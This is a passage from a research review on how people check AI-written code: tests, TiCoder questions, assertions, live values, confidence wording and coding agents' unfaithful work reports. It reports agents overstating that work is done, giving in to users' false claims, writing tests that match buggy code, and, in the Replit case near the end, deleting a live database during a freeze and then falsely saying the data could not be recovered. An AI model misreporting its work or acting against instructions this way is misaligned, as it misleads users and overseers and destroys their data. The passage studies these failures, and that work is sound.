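The results may make the problem look harder than it is in one respect, because people outside a laboratory can run a program instead of working out its output by reading it. Someone who knows that "cat, dog, ant" should become "god, tac, tna" would see that the faulty program returns something else. The students in Zi and colleagues' study knew the correct output for about 81% of the inputs, so running the code would have let them catch many errors that they missed by reading. This depends on having inputs small enough to work out the correct output by hand.

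A little knowledge can also lead people to reject good code. One student saw a function that called itself, a standard technique called recursion, decided this was probably wrong, and predicted only errors. A non-programmer who just ran the function wouldn't have had that worry.

Running the program would not have exposed the flaws in Park and colleagues' tasks. Data encrypted with ECB decrypts correctly, so the program passes the most obvious check. If nearly all the students in a security class submitted code that used ECB, a non-programmer who asked for encryption without mentioning security would have little chance of noticing the problem.

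## Tests and assertions offered for approval

Running a program on an input with a known answer catches many errors that people miss when they read code. A test records the input and the expected answer so that a computer can repeat the check after every change. Coding agents now routinely write tests for their own programs.

### What a passing test shows

A test for the wholesaler's sales page might contain two orders from the North, one of 500 on 5 March 2026 and one of 300 on 30 March 2026, with an expected March total of 800. If the test passes, the code returned 800 for those two orders. The pass is evidence that the code is correct, because code that skipped the last row would have failed.

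Passing this test does not show whether the program correctly handles cancelled orders, blank regions or a file with two Marches, because the test includes none of them. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) points out that testing checks a program on finitely many inputs, so a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that was not tested.

The test's expected answer also has to be right. Suppose the customer paid for the second order in April. The company counts sales by payment date, so the March total should be 500, and a test that expects 800 passes only if the code is wrong. The manager would probably notice the mistake if shown the two orders next to the expected total, but can't detect it from a green tick alone.

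### Tests that repeat the code's mistake

An AI system that writes tests after writing the code may base the expected answers on what the code does. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) gives an example in Java, which can store text in several ways. One function was meant to compare only the contents, so "abc" stored in one way should equal "abc" stored in another. The faulty code treated them as different, and a language model given this code wrote a test that required them to be different. The faulty code would therefore pass the test, and a corrected version would fail.

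When the model worked from a description of the function's purpose, without seeing the code, it wrote a new test that required the two texts to be equal, which exposed the bug. Zhao and colleagues studied 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, and found that adding a description was not enough unless they also removed the code.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs that five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, had written for short Python tasks. They then asked the same models to write tests. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, while tests written in a new conversation, from the task description alone, caught 25%. A test counted as catching a fault only if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

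Both rates are low partly because the researchers left out the most obvious faults and kept the hardest one for each task. The difference between the rates is more informative, and it wasn't due to coverage, the share of the code's lines that the tests ran, which averaged over 95% in both cases. Many tools report coverage, but here tests with high coverage still missed most of the faults.

A non-programmer could have a second agent write the tests by pasting the original request into a new conversation and asking for tests there. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) argues that a second agent helps only if it doesn't pick up the first one's misunderstanding, for example by reading its code or tests. It also warns that two agents running on the same model may make the same mistakes even without communicating.

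Agents that revise tests and code together can also produce wrong code and tests that agree with it. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), most of the agent's failed solutions passed its own tests. When a test fails, such an agent must decide whether the code or the test is wrong, and it may discard a correct test and keep faulty code.

Stronger agents have the same difficulty. *FeatureArc* (2026) studied coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5, as they extended programs in stages. When the agent's own test passed at the end of a stage, the new feature passed the researchers' hidden tests only 52.7% of the time. Among attempts at the same stage of the same task, the feature passed the hidden tests 52.9% of the time when the agent's test had passed and 47.9% when it had failed, so the agent's test barely predicted the hidden test results.

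Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, likewise found that the tests of ten current agents barely lowered the chance of an unnoticed mistake. They also had four models write tests from the request alone. These sets of tests accepted correct human-written code in only 30% to 56% of cases. Writing tests without seeing the code therefore doesn't ensure that the expected answers are right. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) concludes that people still have to check those answers.

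### Asking about inputs where programs disagree

TiCoder, a research system from Microsoft Research and two universities, asks people to check expected answers for a few carefully chosen inputs. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe how it works:

1. A language model writes several candidate programs and several possible tests, each with an input and a proposed output.
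2. TiCoder runs every candidate on every test.
3. It picks the test that divides the candidates most evenly and asks the user whether the proposed output is right.
4. The user answers yes, no or "undefined", which means that the program isn't supposed to handle that input.
5. TiCoder discards the candidates that conflict with the answer. It then asks another question or shows the remaining programs.

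Lahiri gives the example of someone who asks for a program to "find the shared elements from two lists". This sounds clear, but it doesn't settle what should happen to repeats. Suppose the model writes these three programs:

| What the program does | Output for 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4 | Output for 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lists each shared element once | 2, 3 | 2 |
| Keeps every item of the first list that is also in the second | 2, 3 | 2, 2 |
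| Compares every pair of items and records each match | 2, 3 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |

All three programs return the same result for the first pair of lists, so that pair doesn't help in choosing between them. Their results differ for the second pair, so TiCoder asks the user whether "2, 2" is right. In Lahiri's example the user says no, because each shared element should appear only once. The user has then decided whether to keep repeats by answering one question, without reading any code.

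TiCoder scores a possible question by how evenly it splits the candidate programs, dividing the size of the smaller group by the size of the larger. In this example, one program returns "2, 2" and two don't, so a question about that output scores 1/2. A question about the first pair of lists scores 0 because all three programs fall into the same group. If a question split 100 programs evenly, it would score 1, and either answer would remove half of them.

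A plain "no" removes only the second program. The third remains, although "2, 2, 2, 2" is even further from what the user wants. Another version of TiCoder asks users who reject an output to type the correct one, and typing "2" would remove both wrong programs.

Some of TiCoder's questions don't rule out any candidate programs. In one test task, the top-ranked question was about an empty list. Of 80 candidates, 8 passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed, but TiCoder ignores crashes when it scores a question. The correct program wasn't meant to handle an empty list either, so the right answer was "undefined" and no candidates were removed.

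A more serious problem is that all the candidates may share a misunderstanding. If every version of the sales page counts orders by the date they were placed, no input will make their outputs differ on this point, so TiCoder may not offer a test with an order paid for in April. Lahiri also notes that generating many versions of a large program takes a lot of computation.

### Programmers who answered TiCoder's questions

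Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder with 15 people who could program in Python. Lahiri calls them all professional developers, but the study's table lists six people from industry and nine from academia. In each of three tasks, participants saw four faulty programs written by GPT-3.5 and a correct one from a standard set of exercises. They had to pick the correct one or say that there was none, and they could run the code.

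Everyone did one task without TiCoder's questions and one with each version of TiCoder, which asked two questions per task.

| Questions | Tasks judged correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Is this output right? | 84% |
| What should the output be? | 64% |

Only the improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant. Part of it came from having fewer programs to examine, since the right answers narrowed the original five to three or four. But random guessing would have been correct 20% of the time with five programs and at most 33% with the shorter list, so the shorter list probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

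These results no longer reflect how well the AI performs, because current models seldom fail at exercises this small. But Lahiri's request doesn't specify whether the user wants repeats, so the question is still necessary even with a better model. People also seem willing to answer questions of this general kind, as Kumar and colleagues' spreadsheet users were.

One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw the proposed answer 0 agreed with it, but half of those who had to supply the answer themselves wrote 3, an easy mistake to make by looking for a gap in the middle and forgetting to start at 0.

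Approving a proposed answer was easier here, but the proposal was correct. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might not have noticed the error if TiCoder had proposed 3 instead. In another task, both proposed outputs were wrong, and everyone asked to approve them noticed.

### Approving a general rule

A test covers one input. An assertion is a condition attached to code that must hold whenever the code runs, and the program raises an error if it doesn't. One good assertion can check thousands of inputs, but the person approving it has to consider whether it should hold for all of them.

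Kaufman and Murali, whose 86 participants were Python programmers, begin with an example that contains two mistakes. A function should return "true" if any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. A model wrote a one-line assertion requiring that, if the function returns "true", the list must contain two unequal numbers closer together than the threshold. For the list 3, 3, 10 and a threshold of 1, "true" is correct because the two 3s are zero apart. But the assertion skips pairs of equal numbers and finds only differences of 7, so it raises an error even though the program is correct.

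The other mistake is that the assertion checks nothing when the function returns "false". A program that wrongly returned "false" for the numbers 3, 3.5 and 10 with the same threshold would pass.

In the experiment, each participant judged assertions that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written for ten short functions. Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5, and it was no lower when they were wrong.

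Suppose 200 of 1,000 assertions are wrong. People with these rates would accept 102 of the wrong ones and 592 of the right ones, so about 15% of the accepted assertions would be wrong, compared with 20% if they accepted everything without looking. Several minutes of expert attention per assertion would be a lot of time for that improvement, although the participants took about two minutes.

More experience with programming, Python or writing assertions didn't measurably help. Taking longer may have helped, since people who caught a wrong assertion spent an average of 123 seconds, compared with 97 for people who accepted one.

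The most lopsided result came from the shared-elements task, where the wrong assertion raised an error on correct programs whenever a shared element appeared more than once in the first list. Only 10% of those who saw it judged it incorrect, while 92% of those who saw the correct assertion accepted it. These percentages are rough, because only about 14 people on average judged each assertion. Still, most of these programmers overlooked repeats in a line of code, whereas Lahiri's user dealt with them by looking at "2, 2". Running the assertion on the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4 would have shown the problem.

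Some assertions came with a comment describing them, but even accurate, complete comments did not significantly improve people's judgement compared with no comment. Other comments were incomplete, such as one that included the requirement that the shared elements be sorted but left out the requirement that each appear only once. People who saw incomplete comments were significantly less accurate than people who saw complete ones. They were also significantly more confident than people who saw no comment (4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.99), but less accurate (54% against 63%). Kaufman and Murali present this last difference only as an observation.

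An assertion can also be true but too weak. Lahiri describes GPT-4's specification for a program that finds the elements two lists share, which expert reviewers had labelled "strong". The specification required every element in the result to be in both lists, with no repeats, so a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. An automated check found this weakness by comparing the specification with concrete inputs and outputs.

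All of Kaufman and Murali's participants were programmers. They judged assertions rather than whole programs, and they had been told to treat the code as correct. A non-programmer would have to rely on the comment alone, which is worrying because even accurate comments gave little help to people who could also read the code.

### Watching values as the code runs

Tests and assertions usually show whether the final result is right. Live programming displays the values inside a program while it runs, next to the lines that produce them. Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, tested whether this helps people check AI-written code. Their 17 participants were 15 students and two professional engineers, all able to use Python. Eight saw live values. The other nine had to run the code and print any values they wanted to see.

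One task was to find the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a text, with ties going to the pair that comes first in the alphabet. All five AI suggestions were wrong. In the text "agtagt", "ag" and "gt" both appear twice, so the answer should be "ag". A program that picks the last of the tied pairs returns "gt", which looks reasonable by itself. The live display would also show a count of 2 for each pair, which makes the tie easy to see.

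Three of the nine people without live values overrelied on the AI by accepting a program that handled ties wrongly. One of them had relied on a comment describing an alphabetical order that the code didn't implement. None of the eight people with live values made this mistake, and five of them found the problem by looking at the intermediate values.

In the other task, which involved a table of data about dogs, three people without live values ran out of time before they finished judging the suggestions. Ferdowsi and colleagues count this as underreliance. This is a loose use of the word, since the three people had not rejected the two correct suggestions.

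Neither difference was statistically significant. A gap at least as large as three of nine versus none of eight would appear by chance about one time in five. The AI suggestions also came from 2023 systems, including OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The study provides stronger evidence about how people checked the suggestions. In the dog task, people with live values spent 14% of their time in the panel where they could read the suggestions, compared with 30% for the others. They also found the task less demanding. One said, "I was just looking at the runtime values on the side".

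This could help non-programmers, because they can notice that two counts are equal without knowing Python. They would still need to know which displayed values mattered. ColDeco's helper columns do something similar in a spreadsheet, where people are already used to looking at values.

### Concrete questions for people who don't program

In programming by example, the user gives an input and the output they want, and the system looks for a program that produces that output from the input. Kim, the imaginary analyst who wanted people's initials, could type "CMF" next to "Christopher Michael Fleming". Many programs would fit this example. Given William Smith, who has no middle name, one might return "WS" while another returns nothing.

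The description of the faulty formula had seemed right to Kim, but Kim could easily choose between "WS" and a blank as the correct output for William Smith. Finding the row that exposes the fault is harder. Fakhoury and colleagues, who drew on research into programming by example, cite earlier findings that people struggle to think of enough examples to rule out the wrong programs. A system can find such a row for them by looking for inputs on which candidate programs give different outputs.

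Non-programmers can probably answer questions about specific cases better than they can judge explanations, as long as they already know the right answer. For example, a wholesaler's manager knows whether an order placed on 30 March and paid for on 4 April counts as a March sale. Asking about that order could expose an error in the code's approach that the manager might miss in a paragraph about "monthly sales".

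The support for this is indirect. In Zi and colleagues' study, students worked out a program's outputs much more accurately from a description of it than from its code. They were working from other people's descriptions, and might have done better with something they wanted themselves. But in Virk and Liu's study, half of the first group of marketing and sales staff missed that an analysis had tried only one price. The tasks and participants differ too much to compare the two studies directly.

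Concrete questions also don't suit some of Virk and Liu's tasks. A marketing manager doesn't know what sales would be at a price of $850, which is why the company wants a forecast. The manager could decide whether the program should try that price, but that is a question about the method.

A single wrong answer makes TiCoder discard every correct program, even if the other answers are right, so Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential that people can skip a question. Zi and colleagues' students got all three outputs right for only 59% of the descriptions. If TiCoder's users were equally accurate, they would make at least one mistake in three questions about 41% of the time.

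A user's wrong judgments do less harm when an agent keeps revising one program. Cuadron and Gupta gave series of 20 requests to GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra and simulated a user who sometimes rejected correct work. Rejecting one correct result in ten lowered the share of completed projects by at most 2 percentage points, because about 98% of the unnecessary repairs left the work correct. Rejecting half of the correct results removed most of the benefit of feedback.

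They also found that GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 fixed about as many mistakes after being told once which tests had failed as after three rounds of being told only that the work had failed. This is a reason for non-programmers to write "William Smith should be WS" instead of "the initials are still wrong".

### Acceptance tests in ordinary language

Software teams have a format for tests that people without technical training can read. *Bridging Behavior and Implementation* describes behaviour-driven development, in which technical and non-technical people agree on examples of what a program should do. *Bridging Behavior and Implementation* (2026) explains that the team writes each example as a scenario, which also serves as a test. For the sales page, one could be:

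```
Given an order of 500 placed and paid for in March
And an order of 300 placed in March but paid for in April
When the manager opens the sales page
Then the March total is 500
```

The manager can check every line of this test against the company's rules. A computer can't run it directly, so programmers write "glue code" that connects each line to the program. For the last line, the glue code should read the total from the page and compare it with 500.

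*Acceptance Test Generation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an industrial system in which a model turns a short description of a feature into test scenarios, then turns the scenarios into scripts that operate the web page. A non-programmer can read the scenarios but not the scripts. If a script only checks that the page displays a total for March, the scenario will pass even when that total is wrong.

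The manager can check for this without reading the script by changing 500 to 900 in the scenario and running it again. The test should now fail. If it still passes, the script isn't comparing the number. Lahiri recommends measuring specifications in a similar way, by having a computer replace correct outputs with wrong ones and count how many the specification rejects.

*Think Like an Engineer* (2025) argues that the scenario format could give end users and developers a shared language, but notes that many end users find it difficult to define clear criteria for accepting a program. An AI system can propose scenarios instead, but the user then has to notice what they leave out. The scenario above would not prompt the manager to think about blank regions. Vir and colleagues avoid scenarios by letting people state rules about the visible parts of an app.

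The number of scenarios also matters. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) tested a tool that gave users a list of design decisions and tests to check them. Each test had plain-language comments summarising its inputs and outputs, but participants often overlooked these and rarely engaged with the tests. They kept returning to the list of decisions, which was easier to skim. A non-programmer who receives forty scenarios at once may well approve them all unread, so a tool would probably do better to ask first about the few cases where a wrong guess would change the result.

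## Confident wording and reports that the work is done

Someone who skips the tests will probably still read the agent's message about them. After changing the wholesaler's sales page, a coding agent might write, "The monthly totals are now correct. All 12 tests pass and the page is ready to use." The manager may take the confident tone as evidence that the page works, and may also believe what the message says the agent did and checked. Researchers have studied the effect of the tone and the truth of such statements separately.

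### What readers learn from a confident answer

While writing, a language model calculates a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. These probabilities contain some information about whether an answer is right, but users normally see only the finished text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of that information reaches users.

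The study's 301 participants were US adults recruited online, who judged answers to general questions, not code. Each participant read 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. For the exam questions, the researchers measured the model's confidence by the probability it gave to its chosen letter. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". They deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were right.

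Participants overestimated the models' accuracy and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, they rated the right one higher about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. Under the usual assumption of normal distributions, these figures correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.35 for participants and 1 for the models.

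In a second experiment, the researchers used answers that could begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and could come with a long explanation, a short one or none. Each version appeared equally often for right and wrong answers. More certain wording and longer explanations both raised participants' estimates. But participants told right from wrong no better with long explanations (54% on the same measure) than with a bare statement of certainty (57%). A coding agent's account of its work could likewise seem more reliable just because it is long.

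Steyvers and colleagues then used their existing ratings to estimate what would happen if the wording followed the model's real confidence. They kept only the ratings in which the two happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on an answer to which the model had given a low probability. In these cases, participants' estimates were closer to the truth, and participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

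However, the matched wording did not help participants answer the exam questions themselves. Across the exam experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know a better one, so when they chose a different answer they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model's answers to the same questions.

A manager who can't repair code is in a similar position, but has more options than someone taking a quiz. If the agent says it isn't sure about the March total, the manager can add up one region by hand or ask the accountant. An agent that reports its doubts honestly could therefore help people who can't correct its mistakes themselves.

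Beginners may be especially likely to accept a confidently worded answer. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, less experienced programmers had more confidence in the AI tool than in themselves, while more experienced ones had more confidence in themselves.

### Marking doubtful parts of the code

Basing a model's wording on its probabilities is useful only if those probabilities indicate whether the answer is correct. They did for exam questions, where the answer was a single letter. A program has hundreds of tokens, and many of them could be different without making the program wrong, so a low probability doesn't necessarily indicate an error.

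In the code for the sales page, for example, `kept` is the name for orders that aren't cancelled. The model might have given it a low probability because `valid` or `active` would have worked just as well. It might also have given `"date"` a probability close to 1, even though that is a mistake, because the company counts sales by payment date. Marking the least probable tokens would then highlight a harmless name and miss the real mistake.

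Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, compared this kind of marking with one based on what people change. They had nine programmers correct faulty code from OpenAI's Codex model, with six working on each piece, and highlighted the tokens that at least four of the six had changed. These highlights are a best case because they came from corrections to the same code that participants later saw.

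In one task, the code was supposed to convert a number to base 7 but added a 0 to the end of every result. The highlights based on people's edits marked only that 0, while those based on probability marked correct words such as "if" and "return".

The main experiment had 30 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used Python. Each corrected three programs, one without highlights and one with each kind, and had ten minutes per program.

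| | No highlights | Improbable tokens marked | Tokens likely to be edited marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Marked tokens that people changed | | 26% | 65% |

People were significantly faster with edit-based highlights than with probability-based ones, and added significantly less code than people without highlights. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The time limit makes all these figures harder to interpret, because 70% of attempts with no highlights or probability-based ones ran out of time, compared with 44% of attempts with edit-based ones.

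Programmers would have changed some of the marked tokens anyway. Without marks, they changed about 47% of the tokens that the edit-based method would have marked, so the marks raised this share by about 18 percentage points. Marking improbable tokens made little difference, since programmers changed 26% of them with the marks and 23% without.

Even the better highlights can't mark missing code. The base-7 program also mishandled a special case that the tests did not include. Removing the marked 0 made every test pass, but three of the nine people with edit-based highlights, three of the ten with probability-based highlights and two of the eleven with no highlights submitted the program with this fault. The highlights probably didn't cause the oversight, but they didn't prevent it.

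### A highlight for someone who can't read it

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested only programmers, and the least experienced of them struggled to know what to do with a highlight. The four participants with less than a year of Python experience passed 8% of the tests on average, compared with 52% for those with more than five years. A non-programmer would not know whether to delete a highlighted word, replace it or leave it alone.

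The unmarked code could be more misleading. One programmer said, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted". If the agent fails to exclude cancelled orders, there is no faulty line to highlight, and the manager may assume from the lack of highlighting that the totals are right. A model trained on people's edits will also miss errors that those people overlook. If nobody notices that a program uses the wrong date, nobody edits that line, and the tool won't mark it.

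A mark could still help a non-programmer if the tool turned it into a question about the business. For example, the tool could replace the colouring on `"date"` with a question about whether a sale counts in the month of the order or the month of payment. This would resemble TiCoder's questions about expected outputs, though Vasconcelos and colleagues did not test it.

Another option is to give the whole program a single score. The programmers disliked this because a score didn't tell them where the error was. The location matters less to someone who can't repair the code, and a reliable score could help them decide whether to ask an expert. The score would have to be based on something better than token probabilities.

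### Reports with unsupported claims

A coding agent's report on its work also makes factual claims, which can be checked if the agent leaves a record of its commands, edits and test results, as it usually does. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares claims with records in real conversations between software developers and coding agents. It calls a claim unfaithful if the record contradicts it or does not fully support it.

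Of 435 reports, each from a different randomly selected session, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Among these, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

The researchers used a different set of cases to see what kinds of claims go wrong. In each case, a user had challenged a claim and the agent had admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. Of these 339 claims, 235 (69%) overstated success. Every claim in the set was already known to be a problem, so 69% is not the share of all agent reports that are exaggerated. Users may also notice a false "done" more often than a wrong technical explanation, which would raise the percentage.

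Many of the problems would have been visible to someone who can't read code. The last column below suggests a check for each example.

| What the agent reported | What the record showed | A check without reading code |
|---|---|---|
| A to-do list had grown from 6 items to 14 | The agent had added four items, making ten | Count the items |
| A drop-down menu was finished and "All changes are in place" | Separate controls on the same page still had text boxes | Try every way of adding or editing an entry |
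| The new version was "deployed and healthy" | The health check had covered an older version | Look for something only the new version does |
| One audio component was the cause of the silence | The agent's observations did not single out that component | None that is easy |

The user in the to-do case noticed the mistake and asked, "wait, how did we suddenly go from 6 pending to 14?" That user knew the old number and roughly how many items the agent should have added. The manager could check the sales page the same way by writing down a few totals before asking for a change.

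### A database repair that created no tables

Yang and colleagues' main example shows how a real piece of work can lead to a false report:

1. A user told the agent that the program was producing errors about missing database tables.
2. The agent added code meant to create the tables, and reported that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program look for them.
3. The user restarted the server and got the same errors.
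4. After the user objected, the agent examined the code again and found that it was throwing away every instruction for creating a table.

The instructions were in a file that the program split into chunks, and each chunk began with a comment. In an invented version for the wholesaler, one chunk might be:

```
-- Orders uploaded by the manager
CREATE TABLE orders (id INTEGER, region TEXT, amount INTEGER);
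```

The first line is the comment, and the second creates the table. The routine discarded any chunk that began with a comment, so it discarded both lines. Because every chunk began with a comment, the routine created no tables.

The agent had changed the code, so a reviewer who only confirmed the edit would have found nothing wrong with the report. The mistake was to infer that the tables would exist because the program now called the routine. Restarting the server was a better check and required no programming knowledge, but it could only reveal faults that appeared immediately.

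In other cases, the agent had run a real test, but the test covered less than the agent claimed. One agent started a plug-in in 19 milliseconds using a stand-in for the surrounding program, then assured the user that it would start normally. It froze the next time the user tried it. A user who reads only "tests pass" can't tell how narrow the test was.

Yang and colleagues suggest that reports should name the version an agent checked, the conditions of the check and whatever remains unchecked. The plug-in report would then have given the 19-millisecond result and added that nobody had tried the plug-in inside the real program. This resembles Steyvers and colleagues' matched wording, but it identifies the missing evidence instead of expressing doubt. Neither group has tested whether such reports help people make better decisions about AI-written software.

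### The cost of a wrong report, and a tool that checks for them

After a user challenged a claim, dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded work by the agent. The medians were lower, at three messages and 5.6 minutes, but one case in ten took more than 32 minutes. These times leave out the gaps between an agent's reply and the user's next message, so they don't include time users spent reading or testing.

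Users also expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in a sample from other sessions. The false report may not have caused all of the dissatisfaction, since the software was often still broken.

The harms counted here come only from claims that users challenged. If the manager believes a false report and sends the totals to the bank, the harm won't appear in a record of the conversation.

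Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, a checker that runs on GPT-6 Astra. It breaks a report into claims, checks each against the agent's record and looks for the types of problem the researchers had found. They compared it with a much simpler method, in which they gave the same model the report and the record and asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

| | Simple question | FaithDetector |
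|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims it found | 60% | 87% |
| Alarms that were right | 79% | 91% |
| Claims without an alarm that were unfaithful | 10% | 3% |

The test used 2,356 claims from 409 reports. The published scores imply that about one in five of these claims was unfaithful. If a reader asked the simple question and believed only the claims it didn't flag, about one in ten of those would be unfaithful.

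This is promising for non-programmers, who could type the question as easily as anyone else. But the model needs the agent's full record, not just its summary. Confirming that a report is truthful also doesn't show that the program is correct, because a truthful report can describe an approach error. Asking an AI system to look for bugs in the program is a separate check.

FaithDetector missed some problems and raised some false alarms. In one case, an agent claimed that installing software had created a certain file, and FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards. The researchers accepted the claim because the installer normally creates that file. They also caution that their labels and the detector may share errors.

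### Why other tests find fewer false reports

Some tests of recent agents had much more favourable results. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, gave small programming jobs to 14 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Each job had a correct solution, a shortcut that looked finished and a hidden check of what the agent had done.

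Across 12 runs each, most combinations had no run in which the agent both took the shortcut and reported the job as done, while Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice. Twelve runs are too few to rule out an occasional problem, since an agent that misreported one run in five would still show no misreports in 12 runs about 7% of the time.

A separate count covered final messages that reported passing tests when the agent had run none, left out a destructive command, or barely described edits. Gemini CLI produced such a message in 5 of 18 runs and Claude Code in 2, while most combinations never did.

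Agents differed much more when a user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Codex went along without mentioning the contradiction every time, while Claude Code never did in six replies. Users who can't check technical claims may confidently give a mistaken instruction and get back a report that makes it sound right.

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents the much harder job of creating, extending or improving other AI agents, such as one that translates scientific papers. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, two DeepSeek models and Qwen3.6. The researchers compared each final report with the agent's actions, files and feedback, and counted the report as unsupported only if these records contradicted it.

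| What the researchers examined | Problem they counted | Share with the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from developers' own projects (Yang and colleagues) | At least one false or unsupported claim | 162 of 435 (37%) |
| Final reports on creating an agent (Wang and colleagues) | A completion claim that the record contradicts | 6 of 42 (14%) |
| Final reports on improving an agent (Wang and colleagues) | A completion claim that the record contradicts | 3 of 19 (16%) |
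| Extended agents, when someone ran them (Wang and colleagues) | A reported outcome that the agent's own records contradict | 13 of 33 (39%) |
| Small prepared jobs (Parikh) | Taking a shortcut and reporting the job as done | None in 12 runs for most agents |

The definitions alone could produce a large part of this spread. Yang and colleagues counted a report if any of its claims was overstated, while Parikh counted a single, narrow kind of behaviour. The reports Yang and colleagues used to test the detector had nearly six checkable claims each on average. Suppose 5% of claims were overstated, independently of each other. About 10% of reports with two claims would then contain an overstated one, compared with 46% of reports with 12 claims. An agent that explains its work in detail could therefore do worse on this measure than one that only writes "Done".

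The tasks also differ. A small prepared job has a clear end, while a developer's project may involve several versions, servers and copies of the code, which an agent can confuse when it reports on its work. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, the agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the finished work to the wrong copy of the project, a mistake it could not have made if the job were in a single folder.

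The choice of model probably matters too, but these studies can't show how much, because Yang and colleagues give one overall rate rather than one for each model, and no two of the studies used the same tasks. Parikh's results also suggest that the software around a model can change its behaviour. Gemini 3.5 Flash silently went along with the user's false claim in three of six replies in Gemini CLI and in all six in OpenCode.

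A low rate of false reports can mislead the person receiving the software. When Wang and colleagues asked coding agents to build a new agent, 23 of the 42 final reports said the work was complete, and the records contradicted only six. But just three of the 50 agents built scored more than 50 out of 100 on the hidden test cases, so at least 20 of the 23 "complete" reports came with an agent that scored 50 or less. Most of those reports did not contradict the record, which often showed good results on the two examples the coding agent had been able to try.

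Reports of partial completion or failure were more dependable. Agents made 21 such reports across both kinds of job, and none conflicted with the record. A user could reasonably give more weight to "the upload still fails" than to "everything works", though an agent can admit a failure and still be wrong about how bad it is.

### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit by instructing its AI agent in ordinary English. The app used a database of business contacts. Lemkin posted publicly about the project as he worked, and most of what is known about it comes from those posts and from statements by Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad.

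According to Lemkin, the agent's reports were unreliable before any data disappeared. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports his complaint that the agent had hidden bugs by creating fake data and fake reports, and had misreported a unit test (a test of one small part of a program). TechSpot also places these events before the deletion. Some other accounts, including SFist's (2025), describe the invented data as an attempt to cover up the deletion afterwards. This disagreement about the order is a reason to be careful with retellings.

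Lemkin then told the agent to make no more changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent nevertheless deleted data from the live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Masad confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable".

Lemkin discovered the loss on the ninth day, after returning to the project, according to Tom's Hardware and an account reproduced in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The agent confirmed that it had deleted the database during the freeze, but only after he had noticed the loss and asked it directly.

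The agent also wrote that it had panicked when database queries came back empty. Many headlines repeated this explanation, but it is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can write a plausible account of its behaviour without a reliable record of why it acted.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that restoring the data was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, and it worked. LatestLY reproduces Lemkin's 18 July post saying that the rollback had worked.

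A confession can seem especially trustworthy because it makes the agent look bad. Here the agent truthfully admitted the deletion but, in the same tone, falsely said the data could not be recovered. If Lemkin had believed both statements, the contacts might have stayed lost even though a working copy existed. He later told Fortune that he should have doubted the agent's account: "I would have challenged that and found out … it was wrong".

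A user who couldn't read code could still try the rollback, given a reason to doubt the agent's report and a recovery function that didn't depend on the agent's assessment. Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate the development database from the live one, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent could discuss plans without changing anything. Separating the databases protects the live data even when an agent ignores an instruction and misreports what it did.

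## People without training who build and run whole apps

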